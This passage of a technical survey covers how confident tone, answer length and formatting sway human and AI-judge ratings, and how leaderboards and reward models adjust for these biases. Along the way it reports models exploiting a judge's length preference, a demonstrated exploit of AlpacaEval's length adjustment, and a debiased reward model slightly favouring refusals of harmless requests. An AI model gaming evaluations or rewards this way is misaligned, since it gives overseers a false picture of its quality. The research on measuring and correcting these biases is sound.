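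The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the error rates above, which makes the remaining answers easier to interpret but creates a selection problem. If the models refused mostly on hard prompts, the remaining cautious answers come from easier ones. The checked samples were also small. The percentages imply about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so chance could explain part of the difference in true error rates.

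Assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with quality scores. We can't tell from this correlation whether sounding sure earns a higher score or whether better answers also sound surer. But answers with the same quality score can differ in assertiveness, as Command 52B's were less assertive than Llama 2's.

### Changing only the words of certainty

A researcher can avoid most of these side effects by changing only a few words of the answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, did this with explanations of moral judgments. Each of 800 participants saw one image, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict. The reasoning either had no flaws or had one planted flaw, such as a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

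The researchers then assigned a tone at random, whether or not the reasoning had a flaw. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones "definitely" and "obvious". The versions differed by only 1.5 tokens on average, so length can't explain the results.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
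| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording reduced error reports by about 10 points compared with hedged wording, and the overall effect of tone was statistically significant. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so a researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that tone made no difference.

Park and colleagues interpret the drop in reports as a loss of scrutiny, but their percentages for the three tones probably include clean explanations, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Participants reported errors in about 58% of flawed explanations and 15.5% of clean ones, or 48% overall, which is close to the 46% average across the three tones. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or not. However, the effect was largest for explanations with a missing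 step, which suggests that people overlooked some real flaws.

Some participants may have reported an error because they disagreed with the verdict. When the reasoning contained no errors, 4% of participants reported one if the verdict matched the benchmark's label, compared with 27% if it did not. Using questions with checkable answers would reduce this problem.

Even a one-word swap can change what an answer claims. "He paid" and "he did not pay" contradict each other, but "he may have paid" and "he may not have paid" do not, so hedging could have removed some of the planted contradictions. That would make errors harder to find in hedged explanations, so it can't explain the higher rate of reports there. It could, however, lead a similar study to underestimate the effect of tone.

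The hidden-instruction method measures what happens when a developer asks a model to sound more confident, including any change in content. The word-swap method comes much closer to measuring the effect of tone alone, but only for tone that a few words can convey.

### Measuring how sure an answer sounds

Whichever method a researcher uses, someone has to check that the tone changed. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate assertiveness from 0 to 10, defining it as how strongly and confidently a text presents its arguments. Asking about assertiveness alone is better than asking about assertiveness and persuasiveness together. But the researchers acknowledge that the rating is still ambiguous when a text firmly states that nobody knows the answer.

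Researchers collected scores for 800 texts from 14 coders and used them to train a version of GPT-4o to score assertiveness. Its error was less than half that of earlier automatic measures. They then tested it against 1,868 ratings from 467 Americans, who read less assertive, original or more assertive versions of explanations. The rank correlation between the automatic scores and people's ratings was 0.59 overall, 0.37 within the more assertive versions and 0.05 within the less assertive ones. Researchers can therefore use the scorer to check that a hedged version sounds less sure than a confident one, but not to reliably determine which of two hedged answers sounds less sure.

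Ghafouri and colleagues suggest matching assertiveness in the pairs that people judge for training, so that votes better reflect qualities such as factual accuracy. That makes sense if raters can check the facts, but otherwise it removes a clue to accuracy, even if a weak one, without replacing it.

People don't always agree on tone either. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), three people per language sorted expressions as weak, moderate or strong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English. The two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues started at 0.50 and reached 1.0 after rereading the definitions and scoring again. Training can make raters consistent, but ordinary users haven't read the definitions.

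Two further checks are worth making:

- **Refusals need their own category.** In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people rated definitive answers about 46 points more confident than refusals. If a quarter of the "hedged" answers are refusals, they can produce much of the apparent difference in tone.
- **Neutral is not halfway.** Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on answers with words like "definitely". A study that codes hedged, neutral and confident as −1, 0 and 1 would miss this. It should treat them as three separate categories, and say whether "neutral" means no marker at all or a mild one such as "likely".

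The same hedge can also have a different effect in another language. Rathi and colleagues tested bilingual people on hard geography questions, showing them only the opening words of an AI answer and asking whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese, where hedging is common, than in English. A study in several languages therefore needs a separate tone check in each language.

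### Crossing tone with correctness

To separate tone from correctness, a study needs every combination of the two. The researcher takes questions with known answers and writes a correct answer to each, then a copy with one factual error. The researcher then swaps words to make hedged, neutral and confident versions of both, which gives six versions per question. The hedges and confident phrases should go in the same sentences of the correct and the wrong copy, because if hedges appeared only beside the errors, judges could use them to find the errors.

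Each rater sees one version of any question, assigned at random, and says whether it contains a factual error. Suppose they report errors at these invented rates:

| Tone | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Neutral | 55% | 22% | 33 points |
| Confident | 40% | 18% | 22 points |

Each comparison in the table answers a different question.

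- **Confident against hedged, wrong answers only: 40 − 60 = −20 points.** This is the effect of tone on catching real errors.
- **Confident against hedged, correct answers only: 18 − 25 = −7 points.** This is the effect on false alarms, and here the confident tone helps.
- **The difference between those effects: −20 − (−7) = −13 points.** This is the loss in raters' ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.
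- **The average of those effects: −13.5 points.** This is the general drop in error reports, and it is all that a figure pooled over correct and wrong answers can show.

Whether a confident tone appears to make raters worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones can depend on whether the difference is measured in percentage points or odds. The odds that raters report an error are 4.5 times as high for wrong answers as for correct ones when the answers are hedged, and 3.0 times as high when they are confident, so both measures show a decline. But if the false alarm rate under the confident tone had been 10%, the gap would have narrowed from 35 percentage points to 30 while the odds ratio rose from 4.5 to 6.0. The researcher should therefore choose the measure before seeing the data.

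The third comparison also needs far more data than the first. About 100 independent judgments in each of the two cells give an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point effect on wrong answers. Detecting the 13-point difference between effects with the same probability takes about 380 in each of four cells. Park and colleagues had 800 participants for twelve combinations of tone and flaw, or about 67 per combination.

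In this design raters can't infer accuracy from tone, because half the answers in every tone are wrong. That isolates the effect of tone, but it doesn't show how well raters would do with a model's usual answers. For a rough estimate of that, the researcher can weight the cells by how often a model produces them. Of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, 24.7% were hedged, 73.2% were roughly neutral and 2.1% were assertive. At the invented rates, raters would miss 44% of those errors. They would miss 45% if every wrong answer were neutral, so the models' hedging would lower the miss rate by only one percentage point.

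Raters who judge many answers may also learn that tone doesn't predict correctness in the experiment and stop responding to it. Showing each rater only a few answers reduces this risk. To study this learning, researchers can give one group answers whose hedges usually mark errors and another group answers whose hedges are placed at random.

### Tone in pairwise comparisons

Raters can also compare the same six versions in pairs. Suppose that being correct adds 1.0 to the log-odds of a vote, and that a confident tone adds 0.6 compared with a hedged one. When both answers have the same tone, the correct one wins 73% of the time. It wins 83% of the time if it is confident and the wrong answer is hedged, but 60% if it is hedged and the wrong answer is confident. A study that used only natural pairs, in which correct answers tended to sound more confident, would overestimate how well raters recognize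 correctness.

Researchers can test whether raters reward confidence regardless of accuracy by comparing pairs in which both answers are right with pairs in which both are wrong. If confidence added a fixed 0.6 to an answer's log-odds of winning, the confident answer would win 65% of both kinds of pair. But raters who know both answers are wrong have good reason to choose the hedged one. If the confident answer wins 65% of the pairs in which both are right but only 40% of those in which both are wrong, raters are treating a hedge as useful when it warns of a real error. A researcher who removed every difference in tone would then remove that judgment from the votes.

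## Adjusting the votes after collection

After the votes are collected, an analyst can still estimate how often one model would beat another if their answers had the same length or style. This takes little work because a program can count words and headings in millions of answers, but it requires more assumptions than showing raters pairs of answers already matched on those features.

### Keeping the pairs in which the favorite is not longer

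The simplest method needs no statistical model. If one AI model wins most of the votes and also tends to write more, the researcher counts only the votes on pairs in which its answer was not the longer one.

Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (*SAGA*, 2026) ran this check on a method for training small language models to write more grammatical Icelandic, Danish and Norwegian. The training rewarded complex sentence structure, so the trained model might have won votes just by writing more. Native speakers compared how the model continued the same sentence fragment before and after training. In Icelandic, the trained model's continuations averaged 16.4 words, against 12.8 for the original. The table shows how often the trained model won, excluding ties.

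| Pairs | Icelandic | Danish |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78% (48 pairs) | 70% (42 pairs) |
| Trained model not longer | 77% (19 pairs) | 76% (14 pairs) |
| Trained model longer | 78% (29 pairs) | 66% (28 pairs) |

The trained model still won 77% of the Icelandic votes when it had no advantage in length, so length is unlikely to explain the whole preference, though it could explain some of it. The 77% is based on 43 decided votes. If those votes were independent, the 95% interval would be about 64% to 89%, but they aren't, because three people judged each pair. A length effect of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed in a sample this small.

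The trained model may also win more easily in the smaller sample, because the original model sometimes rambled or repeated itself when it wrote at least as much as the trained one. This is the collider problem again. It would fit the Danish result, where the trained model did better when it didn't write more, although 14 pairs are too few to rule out chance.

The selection has to depend on which model wrote the longer answer, not on which answer won. Discarding every vote that a longer answer won would make the model that writes less seem to win almost everything.

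### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

Regression can use all the votes, including those on pairs of very different lengths. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues adjusted for length this way in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), before today's leaderboards existed. They had trained models on human votes, and the models had learned to write longer summaries. To find out how much of the improvement was due to length, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted each vote from the model that wrote the summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. That logarithm is zero when the lengths are equal, so the remaining terms give the win rate at equal length. The adjustment lowered their best model's win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 65%.

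Li and colleagues brought a similar adjustment to Chatbot Arena in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), named for the research group that then ran the site. They call it style control. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The z terms measure the differences between the two answers in length (in tokens), headers, bold phrases and lists. Each γ is a coefficient that shows how strongly that difference goes with winning. The regression estimates the γs and the models' scores together, and each score then describes a model's strength when the two answers have the same style. Each z has the same form:

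z = normalize( (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count) )

Dividing the difference by the sum makes it proportional. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 20 / 60, or 0.33. This works for length but less well for headers and lists, because one header against none gives 1, and so do twenty headers against none. If neither answer has a header, the fraction is 0 / 0, and the analyst has to define it as zero.

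LMSYS published the coefficients for three versions of the model:

| Style terms in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting when the model includes both. Leaving length out more than triples the coefficient for lists, because answers with more lists tend to be longer and the coefficient then includes some of length's effect.

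The adjustment left the top of the ranking alone and moved several models below it a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Style had apparently accounted for much of the earlier ranking of the two small models that fell furthest. Changes in rank can exaggerate the effect of style, though, because many models have nearly the same score and a few points can move one past several others.

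### Sentiment, emojis and the size of the length effect

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emojis and the tone of the chatbot's replies to the adjustment. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Its instructions were to ignore the user's messages and the subject, so a friendly reply about a funeral could still count as positive.

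Length kept by far the largest coefficient, at 0.2381. To turn that into a win probability, suppose two models have equal scores and their answers differ only in length, by one normalized unit:

1 / (1 + e^−0.2381) = 0.559

The longer answer should win about 56% of the time. Two units give 62%. On a leaderboard, one unit is worth about 41 points.

Neither post gives the size of a unit, but "normalize" usually means dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the fraction were 0.3, for example, answers of 325 and 175 tokens would differ by one unit. If A beats B 60% of the time with answers one unit longer, A's log-odds of winning are 0.405. Subtracting the length effect of 0.238 leaves 0.167, or a 54% chance of winning at equal length.

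The other coefficients were small. They were 0.0285 for very positive replies, −0.0258 for neutral ones, −0.0428 for negative ones and −0.0039 for emojis. Emojis therefore had essentially no effect on votes once the model included tone, length and formatting.

The preference for cheerfulness appears much stronger in the raw votes. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Some of the difference may come from how the coefficients are scaled, but cheerful replies may also have been longer or come from stronger models. Very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who asked for insults, with prompts like "Roast me". A single coefficient for each tone averages these users with others who want the opposite.

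Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking after the adjustment, and Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama result drew attention because Meta had entered a version that the leaderboard's operators called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its fall suggests that the customization had worked partly through style. Length may have contributed more than emojis or enthusiasm, since its coefficient is far larger than either of theirs.

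None of these features measures confident tone. An enthusiastic reply can be full of hedges, and a neutral one can state a falsehood flatly.

### What Arena adjusts for now

Arena still offers style-controlled rankings, and while it was called LMArena, it published the code behind its leaderboards as an open-source package, Arena-Rank. But its FAQ and changelog don't list the style features now in use, so it is unclear whether they are still the four from 2024 or whether they include sentiment.

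Style control is probably still the default on Arena's Text leaderboard, though this too is an inference. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the company made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for its Search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. This implies that style control was the default on other leaderboards. The company states in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* that it has logged all changes of method since July 2025, and the log shows no change to the Text leaderboard's default up to late October 2026. Anyone who cites an Arena rank should give the date and state whether style control was on.

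Arena added two other terms in May 2026, after it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters in those comparisons favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. The position term is easier to justify than the length term, because an answer's place on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. Correcting for length may remove credit that an answer deserves.

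### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's fixed reference answers all come from one baseline model. Its judge is the language model GPT-4 Turbo, so any adjustment to the results reflects that model's preferences rather than people's.

Dubois and colleagues adjust its results by asking what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They model each judgment as follows:

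P(m beats b) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (length_m − length_b) / SD ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here m is the model under test, b is the baseline, and SD is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The θ terms are the models' general strengths. The last term allows for the difficulty of prompt x, since a baseline may be much better at coding than at other tasks. The tanh function flattens large differences in length. A difference of one SD counts as 0.76 and two SDs as 0.96, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one.

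After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero, calculate the win rate on each prompt and average the results. This average still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 60% into 40%.

Dubois and colleagues present the result as an estimate of a direct effect, with length as an unwanted mediator. To estimate a controlled direct effect, the formula has to account for everything that influences both length and the verdict. It accounts for the prompt's difficulty but not the content of each answer. If a model gives longer answers on some prompts because it has more relevant information to give, the length coefficient includes part of that information's effect on the verdict.

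The adjustment does make the benchmark harder to game. The researchers told models to be as concise or as detailed as possible and compared the win rates:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview | Original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 preview | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

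The range from concise to detailed shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 preview, but only from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1. The detailed answers may really have been better, or the adjustment may have been incomplete.

An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places in the ranking. Several open models that had gone through preference training each dropped eight places, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the models' developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

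The adjusted ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. This is good evidence that the benchmark predicts people's votes better after the adjustment, probably because GPT-4 Turbo had favored long answers more than people do. The higher correlation is only weak evidence that the adjustment isolates a direct effect, however. People's votes on Chatbot Arena also favor long answers, so a perfect estimate of quality at equal length might agree with them less.

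### Clinicians and everyday chat users

Two later leaderboards applied the same approach to other groups of voters. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who compared answers to their own medical questions. Its model included each answer's length in characters, its headers, lists and bold text, and whether it cited sources.

| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval | Win rate for one more unit |
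|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 65% |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 | 40% |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 | 53% |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 | 53% |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 | 52% |

Winning answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for losing ones. Since the length coefficient was not statistically significant, Wu and colleagues conclude that length adds little to perceived quality once the model includes the other factors. That conclusion is too firm, because the coefficient's interval includes Arena's value of 0.238. Clinicians may care about length as much as Arena's visitors do, and 1,571 votes are too few to tell.

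Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first place to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro from second to first. Flash Thinking's rating fell from 1139 to 1093, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 882 to 932, though it stayed near the bottom. The ratings before and after adjustment correlated at 0.96, which the researchers take as a sign that the ranking is robust. But the 95% intervals for these ratings extend 35 to 65 points either way, so the order of the top models was uncertain with or without the adjustment.

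Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes from users of the company's chat application. The company occasionally invited them to choose between two replies mid-conversation, and they could decline before seeing either. A reply 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These figures are unadjusted, so they also reflect anything else the longer replies did better.

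Scale AI controlled for the difference in tokens, the difference in the number of formatting elements, and the difference in loading time. The report gives changes in rank but no coefficients:

| Model | Original rank | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
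| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest replies and lost the most from the length adjustment. o3 often returned plain text and gained four places when the adjustment covered formatting alone. Users also tended to prefer slower replies. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could be responsible.

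These length effects can't be ranked by size across the leaderboards, because the meaning of a coefficient of 0.2 depends on how each leaderboard measures length. Arena and MedArena use proportional differences, SEAL Showdown uses the number of tokens, and AlpacaEval flattens large differences.

### When something unmeasured affects both length and votes

LMSYS concedes that its analysis is observational and gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains each step is longer and may also be better. If the regression has no measure of the explanation, it attributes the explanation's effect on votes to length.

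The two-facts example shows how much this can distort the estimate. Each fact is worth 0.3 in log-odds and each word 0.004. Suppose that every 100 extra words in the data contain two extra facts, as they do in answer A. Those 100 words then add 1.0 to the log-odds, 0.6 from the facts and 0.4 from length, so a regression on length alone will estimate 0.010 per word instead of 0.004. Subtracting this estimated length effect removes A's entire advantage of 1.0 and lowers its win rate from 73% to 50%, when the correct figure at equal length is 65%.

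One sign of this problem is a length coefficient that shrinks when the analyst adds a measure of the suspected cause, such as the number of facts or the type of prompt. The coefficient for lists fell in this way, from 0.111 to 0.031, when the model included length. A stable coefficient does not rule the problem out. Arena's length coefficient hardly changed when the model also included formatting (0.267 to 0.249), but headings and bullets are a poor measure of how many facts an answer contains.

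New votes on answers with and without padding, as in the experiment described earlier, give a better test of the regression's length coefficient. If the coefficient of 0.010 per word were right, an answer with 100 words of padding would beat the original 73% of the time. If the true effect is 0.004 per word, the padded answer will win only 60% of the time, and the gap shows that the regression has attributed some of the effect of content to length. Padding that annoys raters would also widen the gap, so the padding should read like the models' usual filler.

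### When raters prefer a middle length

Style control assumes that if a longer answer has an advantage, an even longer one has a bigger advantage. With the tanh function in AlpacaEval, the advantage can level off but never reverse. However, human raters can find an answer too long. One clinician on MedArena called a reply "a bit unwieldy" and wanted a brief one.

Suppose raters like 300-word answers best, and answers of 100 or 500 words both lose 1.0 in log-odds relative to them. A 300-word answer then wins 73% of the time against either. It is the longer answer in one kind of pair and the shorter in the other, so if the data contain equal numbers of both, a single coefficient for the difference in words comes out at zero. The analyst concludes that length doesn't matter, and the adjustment fails to remove the advantage a model gets from usually writing 300 words.

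To detect this, the analyst groups the pairs by the lengths of both answers and compares the predicted win rates with the actual ones. Here the formula would predict 50% for pairs whose actual rates are 73% and 27%. The check works only if each model's answers vary in length. If one model always wrote 300 words and the others always wrote 100 or 500, the formula could fit every vote perfectly by giving the first model a higher score.

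The remedy is to compute a value from each answer's length separately and use the difference between the two values. A simple version adds a term for length_A² − length_B². Squaring the difference instead, as in (length_A − length_B)², would be a mistake. The result is the same whichever answer is longer, so swapping A and B would no longer turn a 60% chance of winning into 40%.

### When too few pairs have equal lengths

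A regression will produce a win rate at equal length even if no two answers in the data were equally long. The figure then depends on the formula's assumed shape rather than on votes between equally long answers. JudgmentBench is an extreme case of this problem, because the better document was longer in 99.3% of comparisons.

Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit the length adjustment. They cut a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters each, leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%. But because the short answers were all terrible and the full-length ones were all good, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

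Penalizing large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, because it makes the formula attribute poor results to the model's general strength before length. A simpler adjustment, which averages the model's win rate on pairs where its answer is longer with its win rate on pairs where its answer is shorter, did much worse. The same attack raised its result by 40.8 points, because half of the average then depended on a few selected answers.

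Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates one for each. A shared coefficient helps when a model's answers are nearly always longer than its rivals', because votes on other models can help separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. But it assumes that 100 extra words have the same effect on votes whichever model writes them. If one model uses them for examples and another for repetition, the adjustment will be unfair to at least one of them.

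Weak overlap often shows up as wide intervals and as large coefficients with opposite signs for features that usually occur together. MedArena's coefficients for bold text and lists fit this pattern. Chatbots often start a bullet point with a bold phrase, so few answers have much of one and little of the other. The counting method Wu and colleagues describe could make the two even harder to separate, because it counts an asterisk followed by a space as a list item, and a bold phrase often ends with those characters in the underlying text. The coefficients therefore may not mean that clinicians dislike lists.

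A useful first step is to count the pairs in which the two answers differ in length by less than about 10%. About 400 independent votes on such pairs give a win rate with a margin of error of 5 points. If there are only a few dozen, or if the adjusted win rate changes a lot when the analyst adjusts for the ratio of the lengths instead of the difference in words, the data can't support a precise figure.

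### When the adjustment removes real quality

Even with a correct coefficient, the adjustment can be too large. In the two-facts example, removing the true effect of length gives A a win rate of 65%, but A would win 70% of the time if someone cut only its padding. A style-controlled ranking doesn't distinguish padding from words that state facts, so it can undervalue a model whose answers are long because they are complete.

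SEAL Showdown's adjustment for loading time carries a similar risk. Versions of Claude that think before replying are slower, and they beat the ordinary versions on hard prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) from second place to seventh. If the longer wait produced better replies, some of that drop was a penalty for quality. The ranking without that adjustment would be more useful to someone choosing a model for hard problems.

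The analyst can't detect this kind of error from the votes alone and needs some outside measure of quality. On questions with known answers, the analyst can check whether the more accurate models rise or fall after the adjustment. If they fall, the adjustment is probably removing credit for accuracy along with credit for length. The analyst can run a similar check on pairs in which someone has deleted useful content from one answer. The complete answer should still win after the adjustment. If its advantage disappears, the length term includes the effect of the missing content.

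## Removing an attribute's influence in training

An error in an adjusted reward changes the model that learns from it, whereas readers misled by an error in an adjusted leaderboard can still go back to the raw votes. Training keeps pushing the policy toward answers that the reward scores highly, so a small mistake in the reward can affect everything the policy writes.

Developers can try to remove a bias by changing the reward model's training pairs, its design, its scores, or the final reward the policy receives. Most published methods target length.

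### Changing the training pairs

A reward model learns to favor length because longer answers are usually preferred in its training data. Kim and colleagues weaken that link by adding new pairs of answers to that data.

1. A language model rewrites A at B's length and B at A's length, several times each, keeping the meaning the same. A classifier discards rewrites whose meaning has changed.
2. The reward model compares each rewrite with the other original answer. If its preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, the method flags the pair as length-biased.
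3. For a flagged pair, the method adds a training example in which B beats the shortened A.
4. It also adds examples in which A beats a version of itself that has the same length but worse content.

In step 3, the reward model, rather than a person, labels the examples by comparing the responses at equal length, so the new examples could strengthen its other biases. Step 1 also isn't always possible. In the two-facts example, A is still 60 words longer than B after an editor removes A's padding, so it may be impossible to cut A to B's length without losing facts.

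*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 works on removing biases from training, including this one. A policy trained on the new reward model wrote shorter answers than one trained on an ordinary reward model, and had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.0%. The gain is large, but it comes from a single base model and has no error bars. The test of the reward model itself used only pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so a reward model that always favored the shorter answer would have passed.

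*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trains a reward model without a list of nuisance attributes. A language model names the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one of those qualities better or worse. The method labels the better version as preferred in each new pair. To weaken the influence of everything else, it also attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, neither egg answer would help someone change a tire, so the reward model learns to score them equally for that question, even though the second has a heading, more words and a more confident tone. Those features may have more influence on its scores when both answers are relevant.

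The method raised average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, a fixed set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. It also helped in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. However, the reward model picked refusals of harmless requests slightly more often at every value of N, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. In policy training, according to Lamparth and colleagues, the method raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%.

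### Splitting the reward model's score

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the score that enters the Bradley-Terry formula is their sum:

score(x, y) = quality(x, y) + length part(x, y)

An extra term in the loss pushes the two heads apart:

extra loss = |corr(quality, length)| − corr(length part, length)

Training pushes the quality head's scores to be uncorrelated with length and the length head's scores to follow length closely. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone.

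On held-out votes, the correlation between ODIN's quality head and length fell to nearly zero. Policies trained on that head's scores also did better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. When Kim and colleagues re-implemented ODIN, the trained model's length-controlled win rate was only 12.2%. The model had scored 17.0% before this training, so the run may have failed. Zero correlation is also the wrong target when better answers really are longer.

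The response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (2026) avoids this by teaching the reward model when length matters. The ordinary formula compares two answers to one prompt, while this one compares two prompts for the same answer:

P(prompt x fits answer y better than x′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x′, y)))

A reward model can be trained to score a 250-word answer higher for a plain question than for the same question with "in under 100 words" added. Since the answer is identical, its length alone can't explain the difference, and the reward model has to learn whether the length fits the request. Policies trained with this method improved on the baseline. The developers also tested the reward model for formatting bias, but they did not check whether the policy's formatting changed.

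### Correcting the finished score

Post-hoc calibration leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores afterwards:

corrected score = R(x, y) − f(length of y)

R is the original score, and f is the typical score for answers of about the same length. The developer estimates f with a regression that gives the most weight to answers closest in length. Suppose answers of around 100 words average 2.0 and those of around 200 words average 3.0. Subtracting these averages lowers a 200-word answer's score from 3.4 to 0.4 and a 100-word answer's score from 2.6 to 0.6, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

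This correction assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so it can remove credit for facts that make an answer longer, just as a regression on votes can. In published results, calibration still raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. Training with DPO on the calibrated scores raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points compared with training on the uncalibrated scores.

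Other methods change what happens inside a trained reward model as it scores an answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) takes the reward model's final internal representation of long answers and of short answers to the same prompts, and finds the average difference between them. This gives a direction d, scaled to length 1, which the method removes from the representation h of every new answer:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

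The method significantly reduced an older reward model's usual preference for long answers. The paper also found that earlier attempts to remove length bias had gone too far in some newer reward models, which scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead intervenes on individual neurons to address five types of bias at once. The researchers tried seven settings for each type, from 50 to 5,000 neurons, for 16,807 combinations in total. Treating several biases together is an advantage over calibration, which handles only length. But choosing the best of so many combinations on one set of examples can favor settings that happen to suit those examples, so it matters that the researchers then evaluated the alignment of two language models.

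### Penalizing length while the policy trains

The simplest method subtracts a charge for length from the reward that the policy receives:

reward = R(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The developer sets λ. At λ = 4, an answer that is 100 tokens longer has to score 4 points higher to offset the penalty. If the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, an answer that scores 4 points higher than another should win 98% of the time. The same λ can therefore be a mild penalty for one reward model and a severe one for another whose scores vary less.

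R-DPO applies this penalty to DPO by subtracting a multiple of the answer's length from the score DPO assigns. It makes answers shorter, but it doesn't always remove length's influence on what the policy has learned. In 11 of 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in that score on the policy's own answers. In one summarization setting, two penalty strengths lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% and 44%. R-DPO's developers called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither assessment accounts for variation between runs.

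### What can happen when a bias is removed

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from fixed sets of answers that the trained policy did not write. Lamparth and colleagues call the data used to measure a reward's bias, such as RewardBench's pairs, the audit distribution. The policy-induced distribution consists of the usual prompts and the answers a policy writes to them after training on the reward, so it changes whenever the reward changes.

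To judge a correction, researchers compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the correction changed the true quality of the answers or any nuisance attribute other than the one it targeted.

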